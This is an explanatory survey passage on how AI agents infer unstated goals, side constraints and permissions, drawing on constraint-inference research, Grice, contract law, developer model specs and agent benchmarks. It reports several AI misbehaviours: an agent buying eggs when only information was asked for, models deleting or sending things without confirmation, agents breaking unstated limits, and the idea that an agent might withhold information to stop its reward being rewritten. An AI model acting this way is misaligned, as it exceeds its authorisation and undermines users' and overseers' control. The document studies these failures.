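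The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. At some weight λ̄, the penalty outweighs every possible gain, so the agent always chooses the default, which by assumption causes no loss. The weight can therefore never climb more than one step above λ̄. Since each loss pushes it up, the total loss has a limit too. If the weight starts at λ₀, no more than one step above λ̄, the average loss over the first n actions is at most

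α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

If λ̄ is 2 and the weight starts at 0, the added term is 21/n. The limit is 26% after 100 actions and 6% after 2,100. This limit holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

This answers the worry about jumping over the useful weights, but not the central objection. The proof assumes a safe default, which a driving agent may lack. It also assumes that every other action differs from the default in at least one overseer's score, and that the system learns the true loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and short delays in this feedback weaken the limit only slightly. But somebody must first define the loss, which means saying which outcomes are bad. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A 5% loss rate may be tolerable when the losses are clumsy edits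 to a document, but not when a single loss is the permanent deletion of a photo library.

Another approach is to tell the agent what each tool changes, so that it does not have to measure the change afterwards. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated world in which every tool has one of four labels. A "pure" tool only calculates, and a "read" tool inspects the world without changing it. A "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A "destructive" tool makes a change that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, paying money or sending an email.

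Each label comes with a rule. The agent should skip a calculation when it already has the answer, and should not repeat a look-up unless something has changed. It should read the current state before writing to it. It should propose a destructive action and wait for the user to agree before taking it. A program can check most of this by replaying the agent's actions against the labels, without a human or a second model as judge.

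The researchers trained small open models on examples of good conduct in this world. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training, from 52% to 81% on harder tasks of new kinds, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Before training, the model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in one set of tests. Training it to suppress bad actions added nothing to what it learned from good examples.

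The models' efficient habits carried over to unfamiliar tools, but their caution only partly did. They had learned to ask before using particular tools, and they lost much of that habit when the tools' names changed. Putting the labels in the tool descriptions helped only a little.

Labeling tools as destructive or not also has a limit that better training would not remove, because the same delete command can remove a worthless cache or the only copy of a photo. If the command is labeled destructive, the agent must ask before deleting any cache, which may lead the user to approve requests without reading them. If it is not, the agent can delete the photo without asking. To ask only about the photo, the agent needs some idea of which files the user cares about.

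## Learning constraints from behaviour

An agent can learn which files a user cares about by watching the user. Someone who spends half an hour clearing caches, when deleting one photo folder would take a second, probably has a reason to keep the photos. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference, from what people do to the reward they seem to be pursuing. Constraint inference usually takes the reward as known and looks for the limits people respect while pursuing it.

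### Explaining a detour with a ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal task, which is a model of the environment with a simple reward and no constraints. For someone crossing a room, the reward might favour short routes. They assume that people choose better routes more often, but not always the best one. The probability of a route is

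P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

where R is the total reward for the route and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes. A ban removes some routes from that sum, so Z falls and every remaining route becomes more likely. The algorithm uses this to choose bans:

1. Calculate how likely each course of action is under the nominal task.
2. For each candidate ban, add up the probability of everything it would rule out.
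3. Discard any ban that rules out something a demonstrator did.
4. Add the ban that rules out the most probability, since this makes the demonstrations most likely.
5. Recalculate, and repeat until the next ban would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

Each candidate ban covers a single state, action or feature of the environment, because if a candidate could combine any number of these, the best explanation would always be a ban on everything that nobody did. Adding bans one at a time may miss the best combination. However, Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two bans rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that longer lists rule out at least about 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

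Suppose the nominal model predicts that a laptop user who needs space will delete the photo library in 60% of clean-ups and the address book in 1%. Over ten clean-ups, the user deletes neither. A ban on deleting the photos makes each of these clean-ups 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Also banning deletion of the address book makes each one only 1.026 times as likely again. With the threshold that Scobee and Sastry chose for their experiments, the algorithm adds a ban only if it rules out more than about 9.5% of the behaviour that the model still predicts, however many demonstrations there are. It therefore bans deleting the photos but not the address book. The user may value the address book just as much, but deleting it was never an attractive way to free space.

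The same calculation can lead the algorithm to infer a constraint from a habit. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the user starting with the downloads folder, and the user always does, a ban on starting anywhere else doubles the likelihood of every clean-up. The algorithm would therefore add the ban, even though the order is incidental. A threshold high enough to exclude this ban would nearly exclude the constraint on the photos too.

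In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and some forbidden states. It missed a forbidden diagonal move that hardly any sensible route would have used. Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. They learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, and then inferred the obstacle from the detours. The algorithm put the obstacle in the right place, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three clear squares as forbidden.

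The algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the user deleted one blurred photo, the algorithm cannot infer a ban on deleting photos, though it might infer a ban on deleting sharp photos if the model distinguishes them from blurred ones. Scobee and Sastry also count physical limits as constraints. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h and a weak engine keeps its acceleration below 4 m/s². The recorded drives don't show which limit is a rule and which is physical, but only the speed limit would still apply to someone driving a more powerful car.

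### A ban or a preference

Whether an observer infers a ban depends heavily on the reward they assume. In an invented example, a short path returns −4 and a long one −6. Under the formula above, a walker takes the long path with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.12. The probability that three walkers all take the long path is about 0.0017 without a ban and 1 with a ban on the short path, so this behaviour is about 590 times more likely under the ban.

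But these walkers may prefer the long path because it runs beside a river, which adds 2 to its return. Both paths then return −4, so each walker takes the long one with probability 1/2, and all three do so with probability 1/8. Their choices are now only 8 times as likely under the ban as under this preference. An observer who initially thought the preference 8 times as likely as the ban would now consider them equally likely.

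Watching more walkers helps distinguish the ban from this preference, since each one who takes the long path doubles the ratio. It barely helps when the preference is stronger. If the long path is worth 10 more, seeing a hundred walkers all take it favours the ban by a factor of only 1.03.

Changing the stakes is more informative. If a storm makes the short path worth 10 more than before, walkers who value the long path at 10 more would now take the short one about 88% of the time, whereas walkers who obey a strict ban would still take the long one. Observing their choices therefore answers the exchange question from the golf case, which is whether people would give up the feature to get more of the goal.

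An agent that confuses a ban with a preference may copy people correctly until conditions change. Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The shortest path earns 10 and the next shortest earns 9, but experts always take the second. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would explain this. In a new place, the second path earns only 8. An agent that learned the ban still takes the second path, but an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest, which earns 8.5 after the penalty.

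The survey calls constraint inference an ill-posed problem, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Others try to infer the reward and the constraints together, which adds to the ambiguity. Preferring the smallest set is a sensible way to avoid inferring constraints that don't exist, but people may act under more constraints than are needed to explain their behaviour.

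### Learning a constraint with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers states and actions one by one, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network. For each action in each state, the network gives a score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the action is permitted. Training alternates between two steps:

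1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while avoiding actions with low scores.
2. Adjust the network to raise its scores for what the demonstrators did and lower them for what the policy did.

If the policy takes a shortcut that no demonstrator used, the shortcut's score falls and training steers the next policy away from it. Where the policy and the demonstrators behave alike, the two adjustments cancel out. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network bans as little as possible.

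Anwar and colleagues want to learn hard constraints but use a soft one during training. The network never gives a score of exactly 1, so every action has some cost and no policy could meet a limit of zero. They therefore cap the expected cost at a very small value, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

In other work, the agent is supposed to learn soft constraints. The survey describes methods with a larger cap, which allows for demonstrators who occasionally break a limit because of chance events. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, instead learn a penalty for each violation. The penalty is the nominal reward minus the reward that best explains the demonstrations. This suits a driver who would break the speed limit in an emergency. But if the driver would never run over a pedestrian to save time, a learned penalty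 will be too low for some emergency, because the agent can infer from the demonstrations only that the penalty exceeds whatever the driver stood to gain.

A learned constraint can also correct a badly chosen reward. Anwar's team built a small driving game in which an agent is supposed to go clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it drives onto a golden tile. An agent trained on the points alone stepped back and forth on one tile. An agent that learned constraints from an expert driving proper laps performed as well as the expert.

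*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on a wider range of tasks, using five simulated robots and a highway driving task. No method was consistently best. The paper's own method keeps a range of possible constraints instead of a single best guess. It broke the true constraint in none of the test runs with one robot but in 59% with another. On the highway, it broke a speed limit in 24% of runs and a minimum distance to other cars in 31%. A rival method broke them less often, in 14% and 19% of runs, but earned far less reward.

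Those figures come from favourable conditions. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so the researchers chose the limits themselves and trained artificial experts to respect them, with recorded traffic as the background. All the methods did worse when demonstrations broke the constraint. In one robot task, a version of Anwar and colleagues' method did best, but its performance also dropped sharply when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. When the highway task had both a speed limit and a distance limit, agents broke the limits about as often as before but earned much less reward.

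### Using a learned constraint elsewhere

Side constraints often apply to more than one task or agent, so a constraint learned in one setting should be reusable in others. Anwar's team tested this with a constraint learned from a four-legged robot that was forbidden to go too far in one direction. They applied the constraint to a robot that moves as a single point and is rewarded for going in a circle, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Agents that used the constraint learned by the new method performed as well as experts.

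Constraints learned by two simpler methods did not transfer to new agents. These agents never broke the true limit but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, apparently because the learned constraints banned too much. One of the simpler methods had matched the new method on the original robot, so good behaviour there did not show that it had learned the right constraint.

The researchers also made the transfer easier. Because the point robot has no legs, they retrained the network for it using only position. This was reasonable, but it built in the assumption that the limit concerned where a robot goes and not how it moves. Glazier and colleagues likewise describe their grids by features such as colour, so a penalty learned for one colour applies wherever that colour appears. An agent that started a new grid with penalties from an earlier one learned faster and earned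 more reward than one that started without them.

A learned constraint is harder to transfer when the new agent moves differently. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title describes the difficulty, *Your learned constraint is secretly a backward reachable tube*. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure. A careful driver avoids the cliff edge and also any position from which the car could not stop in time, so a constraint learned from that driver's demonstrations covers both. The stopping distance depends on the car's brakes, so the learned constraint would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse brakes.

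The right limit can also depend on circumstances. In the survey's example, cars merging onto a motorway can leave a smaller gap in slow, heavy traffic than at high speed in bad weather. A fixed gap learned from past drives could be too cautious in some conditions and dangerous in others. The survey also notes that most tests use simulations, so there is little evidence yet about how well learned constraints carry over to real settings.

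### Features that never vary

If a feature is the same in every example, the examples alone cannot show whether it is essential or incidental. Constraint inference can distinguish the two only by assuming how often the feature would vary if it were incidental, and that assumption can be wrong, as with the habit of starting in the downloads folder.

The same problem affects agents that learn from reward. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could still avoid obstacles, but used that skill to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.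 Collecting the coin was constitutive of the task and its position was incidental, but in training the agents earned the same reward whether they pursued the coin or the end of the level.

A success rate can hide this failure to learn the intended goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up coins that happened to be on its way and ran past the others, without seeking them out.

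Varying the coin's position in training made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere in a level. The examples had to separate the coin from the end of the level, but they did not have to cover every position. These were small game-playing agents, so the results do not show how often current systems make such mistakes, but examples in which the coin is always at the end would be just as ambiguous for any learner.

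### What an unbroken vase suggests

An agent can also learn what people want when nobody is acting, because people's earlier choices have shaped the world it sees. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been taking care to walk round it. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed this way of learning preferences in *Preferences implicit in the state of the world* (2019), and Anwar and colleagues mention it among others.

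The strength of this evidence depends on what careless people would have done. Suppose people who did not care about the vase would have a 5% chance of breaking it each day, while careful people would never break it. After one day, an intact vase is only 1.05 times as likely if people are careful as if they are careless. After 60 days it is about 22 times as likely, because the vase would survive that long with careless people only 4.6% of the time. If nobody uses the room, an intact vase is not evidence either way.

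To draw this inference, an agent needs to know roughly how long people have been acting, what they were trying to do and how their actions affect the room. It must also assume that the room's present state reflects their choices, which can be wrong. A vase may be intact only because it arrived this morning, and a floor may be dirty even though nobody wants it that way.

On the laptop, this reasoning can distinguish photos from old log files, which an impact penalty may treat alike because nobody can recreate either. If the disk has filled up several times and the 60 GB photo library is still there, the user has repeatedly given up that space to keep it. The logs take up only a few kilobytes, so their survival is little evidence of whether anyone wants them. The address book is small too, so we cannot infer from the state of the disk that it matters.

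### Data that would settle a case

When the demonstrations fit several explanations, more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. The most useful extra data depend on what is in doubt.

| What is in doubt | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Is it a ban or a preference? | Cases where breaking the limit would gain much more |
| Is it essential or a habit? | Examples in which the feature varies and the principal judges the result |
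| Does it belong to one task or apply to all? | Demonstrations of other tasks |
| Is it forbidden or impossible? | Demonstrations by someone able to do it |
| Does it matter if nobody was tempted to break it? | A correction or a question |

Demonstrations of several tasks are especially useful for distinguishing side constraints from constitutive features. If a user preserves the photos while freeing space, installing a printer and changing the wallpaper, a general limit on the user's tasks explains this better than three separate task requirements. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a form of constraint learning that fits one constraint to behaviour across several tasks with different rewards. A habit can also persist across tasks, so these demonstrations do not replace examples in which the feature varies.

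An agent can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses start and goal points where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. In the two-path example, a sensible request would be a trip on which the short path saves a great deal. Asking is more efficient than waiting for an informative case, though people may behave differently when they know they are giving a demonstration.

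Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train agents to follow several types of demonstrated constraint at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the lack of examples of unsafe behaviour, and shows a quadcopter and a swimming robot reaching their goals with a learned constraint on collisions. Avoiding unsafe data is important in practice because collecting it can mean crashing a quadcopter or deleting a photo library.

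Language-model agents can also discover rules by trial and error. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) added a second model that reviews an agent's failed actions every few steps, guesses the hidden rule behind them and suggests a new plan. This raised the average scores of two small models by about 14 and 19 points out of 100 on five sets of text-based tasks. One rule was that an agent cannot hold two objects at once. If an agent tries, the environment returns "Nothing happened" and the agent can try something else. But a laptop will delete photos even if the user wants to keep them. The agent would learn that constraint only after breaking it, so trial and error is a poor way to discover a principal's constraints.

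Corrections supply evidence that competent demonstrators seldom provide. A user who never thinks of deleting the address book will still stop an agent that is about to do so. The survey notes that people can intervene even when they cannot operate the system themselves. But a correction must come in time, and its scope may be unclear. "Not that folder" could protect one folder, every folder like it, or that folder until the end of the day. Ranking several completed attempts can narrow the scope without anyone stating the rule. The survey describes a method by Papadimitriou and Brown that infers constraints from such rankings.

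Asking the user can settle in seconds a question that observing ten clean-ups would leave open, if the user knows the answer. Asking can also get the user's permission, which an agent cannot get by watching them buy cloud storage or delete old photos.

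## Unstated requirements in an instruction

An agent that has never watched its user work can still infer a good deal from the request itself, as a cooperative listener does from a few words. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Under his cooperative principle, people contribute what the shared purpose of a conversation requires and expect others to do the same. They expect contributions to be true, relevant, clear, and as informative as the purpose requires, but no more.

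Grice applied this to physical help as well as to talk. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not want to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, which would be useful only later.

Grice called what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words an implicature. If a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner", the driver may infer that the garage is probably open and has petrol, although the passer-by has not said so, because the reply would be unhelpful if the passer-by thought it was closed. The passer-by can cancel the implicature by adding "but it may be shut", without contradicting the first remark.

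In the laptop task, the words "before my flight" similarly suggest that the user needs the space during the trip, so clearing a cache that soon refills would not help. The photos are different, because a speaker intends the listener to work out an implicature, and the user who asked for 20 GB was probably not thinking about photos at all. John Searle made a related point with the order to cut the grass. Someone who stabbed the grass with a knife would have failed to obey, although the wording doesn't rule this out and few speakers would think to do so. Listeners know not to do this because they know what lawns are for. Likewise, an agent needs to know what people keep on laptops in addition to knowing how they talk.

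### Implied terms

People who write contracts also leave most requirements unstated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between a principal and an agent. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, which would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's objective. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that such a contract is normally impossible to write. In the paper's example, a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The contract lists no exceptions, but the parties would not expect delivery if a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

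Some gaps in a contract arise because the parties cannot foresee everything, because drafting another clause would cost more than it is worth, or because a court could not verify the relevant facts. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or to let a court fill it when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each in reward design, including unforeseen side effects, engineering costs, unsolved learning problems and plans to revise the reward later. They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

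Contracts still work because law and culture supply implied terms. English judges have a test for these from the 1939 case *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries*. They imagine an officious bystander suggesting the term while the parties were bargaining. If both parties would have answered with an impatient "of course", the term belongs in the contract.

The test also works for the laptop. The user would say "of course" if a bystander asked "without deleting your photos?" and would shrug at "starting with the downloads folder?" The question "without paying for cloud storage?" might make the user stop and think, which is a sign that the agent should ask about it.

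The analogy between contracts and rewards is weaker in other respects. A human agent has its own interests, while an AI agent gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the two share a goal. People also leave gaps in contracts for strategic reasons, such as hiding information, whereas designers do not bargain with their machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this difference is smaller than it looks, because an agent whose reward differs from what people value can score well on that reward at their expense. It might even withhold information to stop people from rewriting the reward.

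A larger difference is that a court fills a gap after the event, when it can make the seller pay. A court might make an AI developer pay too, but that would not bring back the photos, so the agent has to supply the implied term before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the surrounding law and culture, as people do. Today's language models learn much of that background from text, but it remains uncertain how reliably they use it.

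### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, whose latest version dates from 29 October 2026, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the spec's new examples. When a user asks for help comparing job offers, the model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the user correct it.

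Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports other examples, in which the user never states the limits. One user, who mentioned a pregnancy in a separate conversation, asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention only dietary restrictions. Another user asks the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Honesty is a side constraint here, and "by any means" does not lift it because the lie would deceive the airline.

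The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives more procedural advice. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should offer an answer that suits several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and avoid trivial questions. When it acts on the user's behalf, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For example, if a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the model should offer to show a list first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them so that the user can recover them.

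OpenAI added its principle on controlling side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. At first it was a "root" principle, which users and developers cannot override. The 2026 version makes it a user-level principle, which they can override by saying so explicitly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged it to make no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new level suits the laptop task, where a user should be able to tell the agent "delete that album, I don't need a backup" and have it comply.

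Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, separates a user's immediate request from their further goals. It also covers background standards the user might not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language already in use. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too freely, so if someone wants an essay to flow better, they probably don't want its content changed. If Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should mention the second but need not fix it. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, and a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

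Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as placing more weight on character and virtue. OpenAI specifies who can override a default and whether they must do so explicitly, while Anthropic leaves more of this to Claude's judgment. Neither company sets a numerical threshold for how likely or how serious a misunderstanding must be before a model should stop and ask. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that many different principles would support, so they do not help with difficult cases. The airline example has this fault, since almost any principle would forbid inventing a death.

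CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Spec is therefore a poor guide to how well models actually fill gaps in instructions.

### Requests with hidden requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests 16 models on 205 simulated requests, mostly of the kind people make on an iPhone. Each request looks simple but has unstated requirements that the user expects the model to meet. For example, a user who asks a model to "delete old documents to free up space" expects it to keep active projects and files without a backup.

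In another scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one earbud of the colleague's AirPods. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch to mono, so that each earbud plays the full sound, and centre the volume balance, which is set far to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must also restart it. These unstated requirements are constitutive, since the two people cannot listen together without them, whereas sparing the documents is a side constraint.

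A language model simulates the phone by following written rules about what each action does. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement on a checklist.

| Developer or type | Share of scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-pro 48.3%, GPT-5 44.9%, GPT-5.2 33.7%, GPT-5.1 20.5%, GPT-4.1 18.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 39.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 28.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 30.2% |
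| Open-weight models | DeepSeek V3.1 27.3%, DeepSeek R1 22.4%, Llama 4 Maverick 18.0%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.1%, Llama 4 Scout 11.2%, GPT-OSS-20B 9.8%, Gemma 3n 4.9% |

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario, so many of its failures were partial. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 56 scenarios about irreversible harm, passing half of them. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. Longer reasoning added at most about 1.5 percentage points.

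Developers have since released stronger models. The scores also don't measure how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers revised draft scenarios to make models fail and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents could not ask questions, but reviewers checked that an agent could discover each requirement by exploring the simulated phone. When the researchers examined 156 partly successful runs, they found that agents often acted without looking for relevant information, such as a clash in the calendar. Others turned on a feature but missed settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Many of these agents could have avoided the mistake by checking the phone, without guessing or asking.

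### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compares different kinds of missing information. It has a full version and six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses (software that manages a model's context and tools) and attempted every version three times in each, for a total of 20,160 runs.

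The researchers checked whether the agent completed the task and whether it met all the constraints in the full version, including any they had removed from the instructions.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
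| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents do not finish when an instruction lacks a clear goal, so the principal can see that something is wrong. If the instruction leaves out the constraints, agents finish as often as they do with the constraints stated, but they break the rules, and a principal who looks only at the result may not notice.

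The zero in the last row is a harsh score, because the agents had to respect restrictions that nobody had told them about. In one scheduling task, for example, the researchers removed a ban on accessing certain information. If nothing else suggests the ban, an agent that accesses the information has not shown bad judgement. The row for ambiguous constraints is better evidence of a weakness, because those agents had some information about the limits and still broke them in more than half of the runs.

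Agents seldom asked for clarification. In three of the harnesses they did so in about 9% to 11% of runs on incomplete tasks, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. The harness affected this rate more than the model did. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the same agent's results on the full task. By this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are. Judging from the compliance figures, agents asked in only about 5% to 10% of the runs with missing constraints. A missing goal gives an agent a more obvious reason to ask than a missing constraint, which the agent may never notice as it carries on with the task.

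### Prohibitions in long conversations

Even when an instruction states a limit, a model may stop following it as the conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials of a simulated debugging session with 12 models. Early in the session, the model reads eight formatting rules. Three require something, such as giving the incident number in every response, and five forbid something, such as bullet points. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the model must write a long incident report, which a program checks against the rules.

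Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but always included the incident number. Gamage concludes that as the context grows, models follow prohibitions less often but keep following positive requirements. One possible reason is that a model can copy the incident number from its earlier responses, while avoiding bullet points leaves no text there for it to copy.

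The conclusion is broader than the results, since only four of the models have figures for each rule. In sessions without extra tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 60% to 10%. Nemotron's varied between 43% and 77% with no steady decline, and Gemma 4 never broke any rule. Compliance with most of the other prohibitions stayed high. All four models avoided the word "however" in at least 90% of reports, regardless of session length. Qwen also often broke a positive rule, ending fewer than half of its reports with a required audit mark.

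Incident reports usually contain bullet points, so the strength of the model's habit of using them may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition. Gamage did not test whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade too. This would be worrying because many side constraints are prohibitions. An operator who sees the right incident number in every report might also assume the model is following the other rules. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at intervals. For the most important ones, a block in the operating system is safer because it does not depend on the model's attention.

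### When to ask

Questions and wrong guesses both take up the user's time. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the loss from asking. If an answer would always prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

In the laptop task, suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time. Replacing a deleted installer takes ten minutes, so the agent should ask before deleting one only if the chance that the user wants it is above 20%. If the user would give up 100 hours to get a lost photo folder back, the agent should ask before deleting the folder when the chance that the user wants it is above about one in 3,000.

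Grouping questions can make them worth asking. If an agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of 20 installers, the expected loss is one minute per installer, too little to justify a two-minute question about each one. But the total expected loss is 20 minutes, so the agent should show the user the whole list and ask once.

The agent may also be able to make a mistake easier to undo. For example, it could archive an email instead of deleting it, or copy photos to an external drive before removing them. If restoring a photo folder takes five minutes, the agent needs to ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 40%. Moving the photos to the laptop's bin would make them just as easy to restore, but they would still take up space on the disk.

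Users do not always read what they approve. If a user approves half of requests without reading them, a question prevents only half of the mistakes, and the threshold for installers doubles to 40%. Trivial questions make this worse, as OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec. An agent should therefore save its questions for serious mistakes, and ask them early if the user will soon be unavailable, for example on a flight.

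The comparison does not apply to permissions, because an agent cannot obtain permission by predicting the answer. It also relies on the agent's estimate of p, which will be close to zero if the agent has not noticed a gap in the instruction. Kovalenko and Redchych require the agent to ask before every destructive action, which avoids relying on the estimate but brings back the trivial requests.

### Inferring too much

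An agent that looks for unstated requirements may infer some that the user does not have. If a user asks it to delete an album and it keeps the photos because most people treasure theirs, it has replaced the user's decision with a guess. According to Clubic, OpenAI considers it paternalistic for a model to decide secretly what users really want. The two benchmarks could encourage this error because they penalise agents for missing a requirement, but penalise needless precautions only if these prevent the agent from finishing.

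Grice's theory and contract law both give priority to what people say explicitly. A speaker can cancel an implicature, and an English court will not imply a term that contradicts an express one. The inferred limit on deleting photos should therefore give way when the user names an album to delete. An agent should also use inference to choose how to carry out a task, not to give itself new tasks. In an example from OpenAI, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The model may suggest ways to approach the peer but must not send a message on its own initiative, even if this seems likely to help.

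An instruction's explicit wording does not always determine what the agent should do. If the user seems to have left out a "not", the agent should ask instead of silently correcting the instruction or carrying it out as written. A user also cannot cancel a limit that protects somebody else, as in the airline example.

Sometimes a user's instructions conflict. In another of the Spec's examples that Clubic describes, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once whether the user wants to make an exception, and place the order if the answer is yes. If the same user orders cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask, because the user only wanted to control impulse purchases.

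## What a task gives an agent permission to do

An agent can know what a user wants and still lack permission to act on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. The journalist may well have wanted eggs, but he had asked only for information.

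An agent's tools, passwords and access settings determine what it can do. Its task is what the principal has asked for. Its authorisation scope is what the principal has permitted, which differs from both. The scope includes small steps that nobody mentions and excludes much that the agent could do. It may also exclude part of the request, if the principal had no right to ask for that part.

| In the laptop task | Able? | Asked? | Permitted? |
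|---|---|---|---|
| Free 20 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
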